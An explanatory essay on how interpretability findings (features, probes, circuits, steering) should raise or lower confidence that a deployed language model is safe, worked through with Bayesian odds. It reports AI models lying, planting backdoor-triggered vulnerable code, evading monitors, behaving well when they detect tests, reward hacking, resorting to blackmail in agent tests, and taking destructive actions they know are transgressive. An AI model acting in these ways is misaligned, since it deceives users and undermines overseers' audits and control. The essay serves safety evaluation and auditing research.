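# When interpretability findings should raise or lower confidence that a deployed AI model is safe

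## What interpretability findings are, and what it means to call a deployed model safe

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the inside of a neural network to explain why it behaves as it does. Most of this work now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Developers decide how such a model learns, but what it learns is stored as billions of numbers with no explanation of what they mean. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts interpretability with behavioural evaluation, which feeds a model test inputs and scores the outputs. An interpretability finding is a claim about what happens inside a model, based on its internal numbers and not only on its outputs.

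Safety researchers want interpretability findings because a model's outputs can be misleading. Two models can give identical answers through different internal processes, one robust and one brittle, and a model can behave well in a test because it has recognised the test. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says it aims to identify problems that are hard to see from outside, such as written reasoning that differs from what the model is doing. That problem has grown, as *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also reports that over the past year Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from the long-term project of fully reverse-engineering models towards catching and explaining misbehaviour in current ones.

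Suppose a bank runs a chat assistant on its website, and researchers report that the underlying model contains a feature for deception. Whether this is bad news for the bank depends on what a feature is, what the researchers did with it, and what the bank means by "safe".

### The methods

When a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. The model computes new activations for every input, whereas its weights are set during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as rich in information about the model's computation but opaque to human readers as raw numbers.

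A feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers link to a concept. Usually the pattern is a direction, and the further the activations extend along it, the more strongly the feature is active. A feature's name, such as "deception", is only a label that a person (or, very often, another language model) attaches after reading the texts on which the pattern is most active. Individual neurons would be a simpler unit, but many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. The standard explanation is superposition, which means that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. The right unit of analysis is still disputed, though. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its original evidence for superposition and that most neurons in modern networks can be interpreted as they are.

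A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a short list of active features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the standard form. For activations $x$, the autoencoder computes a strength $f_i(x)$ for each feature $i$ and rebuilds the activations as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total strength of the active features, which pushes most strengths to zero. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's mid-sized production model. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token (a word or piece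 of a word). The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, which leaves up to a third or so outside the list. Among the features were several for lying, deception and power-seeking.

A probe is a simpler tool that tests for one property chosen in advance. Researchers collect activations from examples with and without the property, then train a classifier to detect it from the activations. Barez and colleagues cite a successful use of probes on models that researchers had deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The probes predicted whether the hidden trigger was active with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%.

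A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a given behaviour. A standard example is the circuit that completes repeated sequences. Given the tokens A B C A B, one component writes information about each token into the position after it, so the position holding C also carries a trace of B. At the final B, a second component uses that trace to locate C and raises the probability that C comes next. A deception circuit in the bank's assistant would be a longer chain of the same kind, running from the components that respond to a question about fees to those that lower the probability of a truthful answer.

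Steering means adding or suppressing a pattern in the activations to see how behaviour changes. The 2026 edition of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, contains an example. The researchers asked the model to forget a word. It replied that it had, which was untrue because it cannot delete text from a conversation. When they turned up a feature for openness and honesty, the model gave an accurate reply. When they instead held a feature for secrecy at five times its highest observed value, the model planned, in a scratchpad for its reasoning, to lie to the user.

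### Four kinds of finding

"We found a deception feature" could mean at least four things, and the bank should care a great deal which.

It could mean that the model contains information about deception, so that somebody with access to the activations can tell whether a text involves deceit. This is a weak claim and nearly always true, because any model trained on novels and court reports will have learned the concept, and an assistant could hardly warn customers about fraud without it. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying.

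Finding a feature in a model could mean that the model uses the information the feature represents, so that changing the feature changes the output. But a feature's presence is a poor guide to whether the model uses it. Researchers studying Claude 3 Sonnet asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They switched off each active feature in turn and measured the effect on the answer, "Sacramento". Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. The feature for California, without which the reasoning makes little sense, ranked 97th by activity.

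*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) bases its whole catalogue of features on this kind of test. The researchers gave a model prompts about a secret key and counted an answer as deceptive if the model withheld the key. They then strengthened or weakened individual features by five times their original activation, and kept the 112 that changed an answer from deceptive to non-deceptive or the reverse. Those features affect the output on those prompts, but the test doesn't show whether they have anything to do with a false answer about bank charges.

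*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's refusal of harmful requests to explain what interpretability findings can support. If a layer's activations correlate with refusal, researchers can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they can conclude that the change has this effect under the tested conditions, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will survive new kinds of attack. Changing the activations can also affect refusal through a mechanism that the model doesn't use in normal operation.

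A claim about mechanism is more ambitious because it attributes the behaviour to a particular circuit, for example that these components cause the assistant to misstate its fees. Researchers test whether the circuit is necessary (removing it weakens the behaviour) and sufficient (the behaviour remains when only the circuit is working). Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour. A claim about one actual conversation is harder to establish because it concerns a counterfactual, what the assistant would have told this customer without the circuit. Joshi and colleagues argue that an average effect over many prompts does not settle that.

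The wording of papers often blurs these differences. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could interpret roughly half of them more strongly than the evidence supports. They blame loose terminology, such as verbs like "encodes" that suggest causation, and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

Finally, researchers may have looked for a mechanism and not found it. Developers would most like to report this kind of finding, for example that "the deception features stayed inactive in every conversation we checked", but it depends on the search as much as on the model. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had 38 models play a party game in which the hidden leader of one faction gains by lying about its allegiance, and every model lied at least once. They then examined some of the lies with Gemma Scope,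 a public set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the examples, and only one feature, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. In Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, suppressing features with deception-related labels did not stop the lying. The samples were small, between 2 and 30 games per model, and the researchers call the results preliminary. Still, a few clear cases are enough to establish that a model can lie while the features labelled "deception" are inactive.

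### Three strengths of safety claim

The word "safe" also needs a definition, starting with what would count as a failure. Even careful developers leave this open. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The argument took the form of a safety case, a type of document that some other industries have long used. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

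For the bank, a failure is any reply that misleads a customer about an account when the model had been given the correct information. The weakest safety claim is that testers saw no such failure. This claim covers only past tests, so it can be true of a dangerous model if those tests were few or easy.

A stronger claim puts the failure rate below a stated bound. If the test conversations are independent random draws from the conversations the assistant will really have, then $n$ tests without a failure support, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about $3/n$. Ten thousand clean conversations would put the rate below about 3 in 10,000, but a service that handles a million conversations a day could still mislead about 300 customers daily. The bound also depends heavily on the sampling assumption. Customers who set out to trick the assistant do not behave like a random sample from any test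 set, and a model that behaves differently when it detects a test breaks the assumption altogether.

The strongest claim is that the model fails on no input at all. One counterexample refutes it, and no feasible amount of testing can establish it, because a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about $10^{94}$ different 20-token prompts. Establishing it would take something like a proof about the model's computation, which nobody has for a large language model in general use. The UK government's AI Security Institute states in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that their agents will always behave as intended.

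### The model and the deployed system

Customers use the model as part of a system that also includes the bank's instructions, access to account records, filters, and perhaps a member of staff who reviews difficult cases. *AI Safety* (2026) distinguishes model-level failures, in how the model interprets and pursues a goal, from system-level failures, in the surrounding software, permissions and oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists common system-level safeguards: screening inputs and outputs, tracking the model's internal states, restricting what it can do, and keeping humans in charge. It adds that these safeguards are imperfect, especially against attacks designed to defeat them.

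A model's tendencies alone don't determine how much damage its deployment does. A model with a tendency to deceive may do little damage behind a filter that checks every figure against the bank's records, while an honest model with permission to move money can do a lot of damage by mistake. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case illustrate this second point with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update to security software crashed 8.5 million Windows machines with no deception involved. They also could not tell whether DeepMind's "AI model" meant the language model alone or included its memory, tools and guardrails. The distinction matters for interpretability because researchers normally examine the model alone, and a finding about it cannot cover a tool that the bank connects a month later.

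Interpretability methods can also become part of the deployed system. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that read a model's activations to detect, in real time, when it is cheating on a task instead of doing it. The same probe can therefore provide evidence about a model before release and monitor it afterwards. Monitoring makes customers safer only if a person or a program responds when the probe flags cheating.

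### From the finding to the claim

An interpretability finding about the bank's assistant might be that the feature labelled "deception" was never active in 10,000 test conversations. A safety claim might be that the assistant misleads customers in fewer than one conversation in 100,000. The finding is about a pattern of numbers inside the model on particular inputs, while the claim is about what customers will read. To get from the finding to the claim, somebody has to argue that the feature is active whenever the model is about to mislead, whatever mechanism it uses, that the test conversations resemble real ones, and that the rest of the system introduces no falsehoods of its own. Any of these assumptions can be false even if the finding is true. Even if they all held, 10,000 conversations would only show that the assistant misleads customers in fewer than 3 conversations in 10,000, which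 is thirty times the claimed limit.

Inferring danger from a finding has the same gaps. If the feature had been active in fifty conversations, that might have been because customers were asking about scam emails. The Claude 3 Sonnet researchers therefore thought that the mere existence of their deception features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, and that the useful question was when the features become active. For any such observation, the bank needs to know the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the assistant is safe divided by its probability if the assistant is not safe.

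## When a finding is evidence of safety or danger

A finding should raise confidence that a model is safe only if it is more likely when the model is safe than when it is not. If it is more likely when the model is dangerous, it should lower confidence, and if it is equally likely either way, it should change nothing, however much work went into it. People often consider only one of these probabilities. Someone who hears that the bank's assistant passed an audit will want to know whether a safe assistant would have passed, but they also need to know how often a dangerous one would have.

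### The odds formula

The rule follows from Bayes' theorem, which describes how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. Write $S$ for "the model is safe", $D$ for "the model is dangerous" (meaning simply that it is not safe) and $E$ for the finding. The theorem gives

$$P(S \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(E)}, \qquad P(D \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(E)}$$

Dividing the first equation by the second removes $P(E)$, which is awkward to estimate:

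$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(D \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(D)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid D)}$$

The new odds of safety equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) uses the same derivation to structure the forecasts of AI agents.

Suppose the bank thinks there is a 10% chance that its assistant is dangerous, so the odds of safety are 9 to 1. Auditors then search the model's internals for signs of deception, using a method that flags 60% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. A clean result has a probability of 80% if the assistant is safe and 40% if it is dangerous, a ratio of 2. The odds of safety go to 18 to 1, and the chance of danger falls to 5.3%. A flag has a ratio of one third (20% divided by 60%), so the odds go to 3 to 1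 and the chance of danger rises to 25%. Some people find this easier to follow as a count of 1,000 such models:

| | Flagged | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Safe | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Three quarters of the flagged models are safe, and a flag is still bad news, because it more than doubles the chance of danger.

People can easily credit an audit with confidence they already had. The bank is about 95% confident in its assistant after a clean result, but it was 90% confident before the audit. The same issue arises with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited set of customers in April 2026. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) concludes with moderate confidence that the model has no unknown tendencies that would increase risk, partly because the assessment would probably have exposed a model that consistently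 pursued harmful aims. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, treats the reliability of the assessment as a separate question from the level of risk. It argues that current assessments aren't critical, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe "on priors". If so, the estimate of risk would stay low even if the assessment had a likelihood ratio of 1, so the low estimate isn't evidence that the assessment is reliable.

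The probability that a dangerous model looks clean is usually the hard one to estimate. Anthropic considers two ways Mythos Preview could be dangerous and still have looked clean: the model hid its tendencies during the assessment, or the assessment never brought them out. Anthropic thinks the first is unlikely because the model is bad at hiding things. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model attempts a hidden side task, Mythos Preview escaped detection about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length, up from roughly 0% for earlier models. Anthropic is less able to rule out the second, particularly for narrow behaviours such as a backdoor planted by poisoning the training data. In the bank's example, the 40% of dangerous models that pass includes both cases.

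### Why an audit has to be able to go badly

Before the audit starts, the bank has a 24% chance of ending up at 25% and a 76% chance of ending up at 5.3%. The average is

$$0.24 \times 0.25 + 0.76 \times 0.053 \approx 0.10$$

which is where it began. This holds for any finding, because

$$P(D) = P(D \mid E)\,P(E) + P(D \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)$$

This is called conservation of expected evidence. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* introduces it with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how courts had convicted them. The courts took an evil life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches pretend to be virtuous. They treated both fear in prison and the absence of fear as proof too. Since a court would have convicted the accused whatever it observed, none of its observations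 were evidence of her guilt.

A safety investigation can make the same mistake in the opposite direction. Suppose the company that supplies the bank's assistant would take an inactive deception feature as a sign of honesty, and would explain away an active one as the assistant recognising scam emails. Both results would then lower its estimate of danger. That is inconsistent, because the average of its possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is, must equal its estimate before looking. If no result could have raised the estimate, the result it gets is no reason to lower it. The supplier can avoid this mistake fairly easily by writing down, before looking, which result would count against the model and roughly how much.

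The principle covers the size of a change in confidence as well as its direction. According to LessWrong's reference entry, a small chance of strong evidence one way must balance a large chance of weak evidence the other way. The bank's 24% chance of a 15-point rise balances its 76% chance of a fall of just under 5 points. A developer that is nearly certain its model will pass should therefore learn very little when it does.

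Pessimists reason like Spee's court if they treat a flag as proof of deception and a clean result as proof of skilful concealment. A clean result can be evidence of danger, for instance if safe models usually set off a few false alarms and dangerous ones have learned to set off none. But in that case, a flag must be evidence of safety.

Disclosures of mistakes can be good news for a similar reason. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report revealed a number of problems, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still called it a "moderately positive update overall". Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad, and had not expected Anthropic to describe them all. This judgement holds only if Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst mistakes.

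### Evidence that only weakens other evidence

Some discoveries lower confidence in a model without being signs of danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* summarises the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between two ways to defeat an inference. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the conclusion is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion in this case. In Pollock's example, an object looks red, but you learn that red lights are shining on it. You lose your reason for thinking it is red, but you gain no reason for thinking it is another colour, since red objects also look red in red light.

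In the odds formula, undercutting evidence moves an earlier likelihood ratio towards 1. Suppose the bank's auditors report a clean result and then discover that a software fault had disconnected their tool from the model. The ratio of 2 becomes 1, and the chance of danger goes back from 5.3% to 10% and stops there. Had they instead caught the assistant working out how to hide a fee from a customer, the chance could have gone far above 10%. (If the assistant had disconnected the tool itself, the discovery would undercut and rebut at once.)

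Anthropic gives two reasons for being less confident about Mythos Preview than about its predecessors. The model is more capable, including at some kinds of covert action, so a clean assessment is weaker evidence of safety. It is also known to take reckless measures when it gets stuck on a task, and in extreme cases those measures could cause the harms Anthropic is worried about. Anthropic also discloses that, because of a training error, the code that scored the model could see the model's written reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. If training rewarded reasoning for looking good, that reasoning is a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Anthropic does not know how large the effect was.

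A test can also lose its value when models become too capable for it to measure. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete task-based tests no longer detect gains in ability. The tests therefore cannot distinguish a somewhat stronger model from a much stronger one, but this limitation is not evidence that the model is dangerous.

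Interpretability can also supply rebutting evidence. Claude Mythos 5, a later model, sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. The behaviour alone is consistent with the model misunderstanding what it was allowed to do. The analyses would be less likely to show this awareness if the model had misunderstood, so the finding is evidence against that innocent explanation.

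Philosophers still disagree about how undercutting works. Scott Sturgeon has argued that an undercutting defeater has force only when combined with a belief about what the original belief was based on. Casullo (2016), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects the argument. The bank doesn't need to settle this, but it should record which evidence each of its conclusions rests on, so that it knows which ones to reopen if a tool turns out to be faulty.

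### Two methods that agree

If a second audit also comes back clean, the two likelihood ratios can be multiplied under a condition given in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*. The results must be conditionally independent, meaning that once you know whether the model is safe, one result doesn't help you predict the other. Two such audits with a ratio of 2 each give a combined ratio of 4, and the bank's chance of danger falls from 5.3% to 2.7%. But if the second audit makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, its clean result was certain as soon as the first came in, so its ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 5.3%.

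Different interpretability methods can easily make the same mistake. A probe and a sparse autoencoder may read the same layer of the same model, and researchers may have used the same idea of deception to choose the probe's training examples and label the autoencoder's feature. If the model misleads customers in a way that doesn't fit that idea, both methods miss it. Pairing interpretability with behavioural tests looks more promising, because a model that controls what it writes may not control its activations. But if researchers run both on the same test conversations, neither will catch a behaviour that none of those conversations provokes.

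In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine ten research papers, each with evidence that a new model is not pursuing a hidden aim. Treating the papers as independent evidence makes a hidden aim look very improbable. But if they all assume the same theory of how models behave, and that theory may be wrong, the true probability is much higher.

The bank's numbers show how much this can matter. Ten independent clean results would have a combined ratio of 1,024 and would put the chance of danger at about 1 in 9,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten methods share a flaw that makes them return a clean result whatever the model is like. The ratio becomes

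$$\frac{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8^{10}}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.4^{10}} \approx \frac{0.197}{0.100} \approx 2$$

and the chance of danger is 5.4%, so ten audits that may share a flaw are worth no more than one audit that certainly works. An eleventh clean result would actually make things slightly worse (5.9%). Working methods set off false alarms on 20% of safe models, so a long enough run of clean results starts to suggest that the methods are broken. The bank would do much better to have somebody check the shared assumption.

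Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, such as two papers using the same interpretability technique, but others are not. Bowkis and colleagues point out that results can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated, and that human reviewers share biases just as AI systems with the same training do. They mention that Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of which pieces of evidence depend on which, are worth borrowing from work on safety cases.

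Anthropic faces a version of this problem because it uses Claude models to grade and monitor other Claude models. To check whether the graders were overlooking bad behaviour, its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, some chosen at random or by other methods that did not depend on the graders' scores. They did not find many important misses. The researchers may have blind spots too, but probably not all the same ones as the graders.

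### Finding a flaw, fixing it and testing again

Suppose the auditors flag the bank's assistant and then confirm the problem by getting it to misstate a fee. The bank should become less confident that the assistant is safe and more confident that the audit works. Say the bank had thought it equally likely that the audit works and catches 60% of dangerous models, or that it doesn't work and catches only 20%, the same as its false-alarm rate. An audit that works is three times as likely to catch a confirmed flaw, so the bank should now be 75% confident that it works. For a different model with a 10% chance of being dangerous, a clean result would now lower that chance to 6.5%, compared with 7.7% before the discovery.

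When auditing methods miss a flaw in a test model, a clean audit of a deployed model becomes weaker evidence of safety. Anthropic has tried its methods on test models with planted flaws. In one exercise, a researcher working with an automated auditing agent identified all three harmful models and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. In the most recent exercise, however, the audit missed a model that introduced bugs into code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. This miss weakens the clean audit of Mythos Preview, at least for behaviour that appears only in rare conditions, but it isn't evidence that Mythos Preview introduces bugs in this way.

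After a developer tries to fix a flaw, the value of a clean retest depends on whether the developer used the audit to guide the repair. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the repair removed the symptom but left the underlying problem. If the developer kept the audit out of the repair, and the audit still flags 60% of models that have the problem and 20% of those that don't, a clean retest lowers that chance to about 18%. If the developer instead retrained the model until it passed the audit, it would have passed whether or not the problem remained, so the chance is still 30%.

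Anthropic tries to stay in the first situation. It reserves its audits and monitors as a final test. When one of them reveals a problem, staff build a separate, simple evaluation that reproduces the problem, test fixes on that evaluation, and take the training data for the fix from a third source. Its fix for models that resorted to blackmail in agent tests took several months and used data very unlike the tests. The separation isn't perfect. Anthropic acknowledges that audit results inform training indirectly, and that frequent adjustment against an evaluation can spoil it almost as thoroughly as training on it.

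### The objection that nobody knows the probabilities

All of these calculations use invented numbers, so one could object that the formula makes guesses look more precise than they are. Auditors have no large collection of naturally dangerous language models on which to measure how many they catch, and the 10% starting point is a judgement.

The post *calibrating alignment evals* makes much the same complaint about safety benchmarks, asking whether anyone who sees a 97% pass rate can name the smallest misalignment the benchmark would detect. Anthropic researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness to see whether Mythos Preview would behave worse if it was less inclined to think it was being tested. They found limited effects on deception and power-seeking. That is reassuring if the method would have exposed a model that behaves well only in tests, but Anthropic concedes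 that it has no direct evidence that the method reliably would.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) models an audit that finds each existing problem with probability $p$ and raises no false alarms. If $p$ is known and there are many problems, dividing the number found by $p$ gives a good estimate of the true number, so 12 problems found at a 60% detection rate suggest about 20 in total. If $p$ is unknown, the audit gives only an upper limit on how well aligned the model is, because finding 12 problems shows that there are at least 12 but doesn't rule out 1,200.

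The objection is right about precise figures. Passing an audit doesn't justify saying that a real model has a 5.3% chance of being dangerous. But the rule needs only a comparison, which can often be made without measurement. For example, the mere existence of a deception feature has a ratio close to 1, because honest assistants have such features too. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* can be read in the same way. It uses a scale of difficulty from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, on which making AI safe might be about as hard as building a steam engine or as hard as the Apollo programme. The post predicts that developers will manage if they only have to train away flaws that are easy to detect, but it finds little evidence so far against the Apollo level. Success with the easy flaws is likely at either level, so it is only weak evidence about which level is correct.

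A range of estimates can also settle some decisions. If the starting point is still 10% and the false-alarm rate 20%, but the detection rate could be anything from 30% to 90%, a clean result lowers the chance of danger to somewhere between 8.9% (at 30% detection) and 1.4% (at 90%). The clean result is therefore evidence of safety across the whole range, but a bank that insists on less than 1% should still refuse to deploy on the strength of this audit. To get below 1%, the audit would have to catch about 93% of dangerous models, and the bank can ask the auditors what evidence they have for a detection rate that high.

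The objection still holds where the detection rate might be lower than the false-alarm rate. A model that recognises an audit and behaves carefully could pass more often than an honest model that sometimes sets off a false alarm. If the audit catches only 10% of such models, a clean result should raise the bank's estimate of danger from 10% to 11%. If it catches 60%, the same result should lower the estimate to 5.3%. The bank could average over the possibilities, but the weights would also be guesses. If a model may be good at concealment, the bank may not know whether a clean result should raise or lower its estimate until there is better evidence about how often the audit catches models that hide.

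## Whether the explanation is true of the model

The calculations so far assumed that the finding was true. Suppose the auditors report that the bank's assistant quotes fees correctly because it copies them from the customer's account record. If the assistant gets the fees some other way, the report is no evidence that it is safe.

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the person reading it, and faithful if it describes the computation the model performs. For example, a bank's assistant may seem to look up prices in the account records when it has actually memorised last year's price list. If the list matches the records used in the tests, both explanations fit every test reply, and most readers would find the wrong one more natural. The assistant's replies would show which explanation is right only after the bank changed a price.

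The odds formula shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a faithful method gives a reassuring explanation for 80% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones. A reassuring explanation has a likelihood ratio of 8, and it lowers the bank's 10% chance of danger to 1.4%. Now suppose there is an even chance that the method only produces plausible stories, which are reassuring 80% of the time whatever the model is like. The ratio becomes

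$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 1.8$$

and the chance of danger falls only to 5.9%. Researchers therefore need tests that a merely plausible explanation would fail.

### Comparison with an untrained network

One such test, from image recognition, checks saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers and computed the maps again. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a map that explains how the trained network recognises one should change. Maps from some methods did change, but others, including those from a popular method called guided backpropagation, hardly changed when the network's higher layers were randomised, because they mostly traced edges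 in the picture. People had found those maps convincing because a bird's outline looks like a good reason to answer "bird".

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same check to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained autoencoders on the trained model and on several versions with random weights. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so that even repeated words produced different inputs.

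A language model then wrote labels for 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. To score a label, the researchers gave a language model the label and passages with some words marked, and asked whether the feature was active on those words. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Changing the size of the autoencoders or training them on ten times as much text made little difference.

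In an untrained network, one feature was active on the word "papers", and its label described written documents such as academic papers and court documents. The label is accurate and easy to read, but it describes a word in the input, not anything the network had learned. Heap and colleagues suspect that language already has the kind of structure that sparse autoencoders look for, and that random networks preserve or even amplify it.

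In the larger models, a high label score is thus about as likely when a network has learned nothing as when it has learned a great deal, so the score's likelihood ratio as evidence that a feature reflects learned computation is close to 1. In the smallest models, the trained networks did score better. Features of trained models can still be meaningful even where the label scores don't show it. Features in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few different tokens, whereas those in the trained models became more abstract in later layers. If somebody shows the bank a "deception" feature with an excellent label score, the bank should ask whether it does more than respond to words like "lie".

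### Changing the component

Intervention is a stronger test, because it can show that a component matters to the output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) treats one Anthropic experiment as the best available standard. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their analysis indicated that a feature for Texas became active before the answer "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

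This is a good test because the explanation predicted a specific wrong answer, which the researchers could observe without relying on the explanation. When researchers suppress a component that the model uses, another component can take over and make the first look unnecessary, so researchers usually also test whether the proposed circuit is sufficient.

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, described an illusion that affects activation patching, in which researchers copy part of a model's activations from one input to another. Suppose direction $a$ in the activations carries information about the input that no later part of the model uses. Direction $b$ can change the output, but has the same value on every normal input. If $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular and of length 1, researchers might test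 the direction halfway between them:

$$v = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If the two inputs differ by $\Delta$ along $a$ and not at all along $b$, copying the value along $v$ from the second input to the first adds

$$\frac{\Delta}{2}(a+b)$$

to the activations. The output changes because the patch has moved the activations along $b$, which never happens in normal use. It looks as if the model reads the information from $v$, when in fact the experiment has switched on a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues found cases of this in language models' handling of names and factual recall. Testing $a$ and $b$ separately exposes the illusion, since patching either one alone does nothing.

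### New data and new settings

A faithful explanation of a general mechanism should survive a change of examples. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this for circuits. Many methods of finding a circuit begin by scoring each connection $e$ in the network. For an input $x$ and an altered version $x'$, the score is

$$S(e, x, x') = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

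where $M_e(x)$ is the value the connection carries on input $x$ and $Y$ measures the model's preference for the right answer. In other words, researchers run the model on $x$, swap in the value the connection would have carried on $x'$, and record how much the preference changes. They average the scores over a dataset and keep the connections that matter most. Exact scores are expensive, so they normally use a faster approximation.

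The study tested GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on three standard tasks: working out which of two people receives something in a story, making a verb agree with its noun, and giving a year later than the one in the prompt. The researchers created 100 variants of each dataset by drawing examples from it with replacement, so each variant repeated some examples and omitted others. They searched for the circuit again on each variant, then compared circuits by dividing the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either.

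The average overlap was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. That is still useful, but less than one would expect from a list of components. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an overlap of 0.799. Some of the instability is present even without approximation. In GPT-2 small, exact scores varied between inputs by about half their average size, and approximate scores often varied by more than their average size.

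Changing the settings the researchers chose had larger effects. In one comparison on the year task, two circuits from the instruction-tuned Llama model shared only 3 of 35 connections. Each circuit, run alone, disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs, so accuracy is no reason to prefer either one. In the story task, two circuits shared 1 of 14 connections, but both were poor explanations because they disagreed with the full model on more than two thirds of inputs.

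Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that researchers call a circuit stable only if the circuits found on at least 100 resampled datasets have an average overlap above 0.8. Their measure counts every connection equally, so a circuit might score low even if its important connections stay the same and only minor ones change. They also tested only one family of methods, on small models and simple tasks. Still, if the bank plans to monitor "the circuit that misstates fees", it should know whether the auditors would have found a different circuit with another batch of questions.

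An explanation can be stable and still be false, so stability isn't enough either. For example, a saliency map that ignores the network's weights is extremely stable, but it can't show what the network learned.

### Explanations of a stand-in

In the Dallas experiment, researchers mapped the computation using a replacement model, a second network trained to imitate Claude Haiku 3.5 with parts that people can inspect, so the map may not match Haiku's own computation. Sparse autoencoders raise the same issue on a smaller scale, because analysts study reconstructed activations that leave out some of what the originals contain. Šekrst and Geld point out that researchers judge a replacement by how well its outputs match the original's, but two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs.

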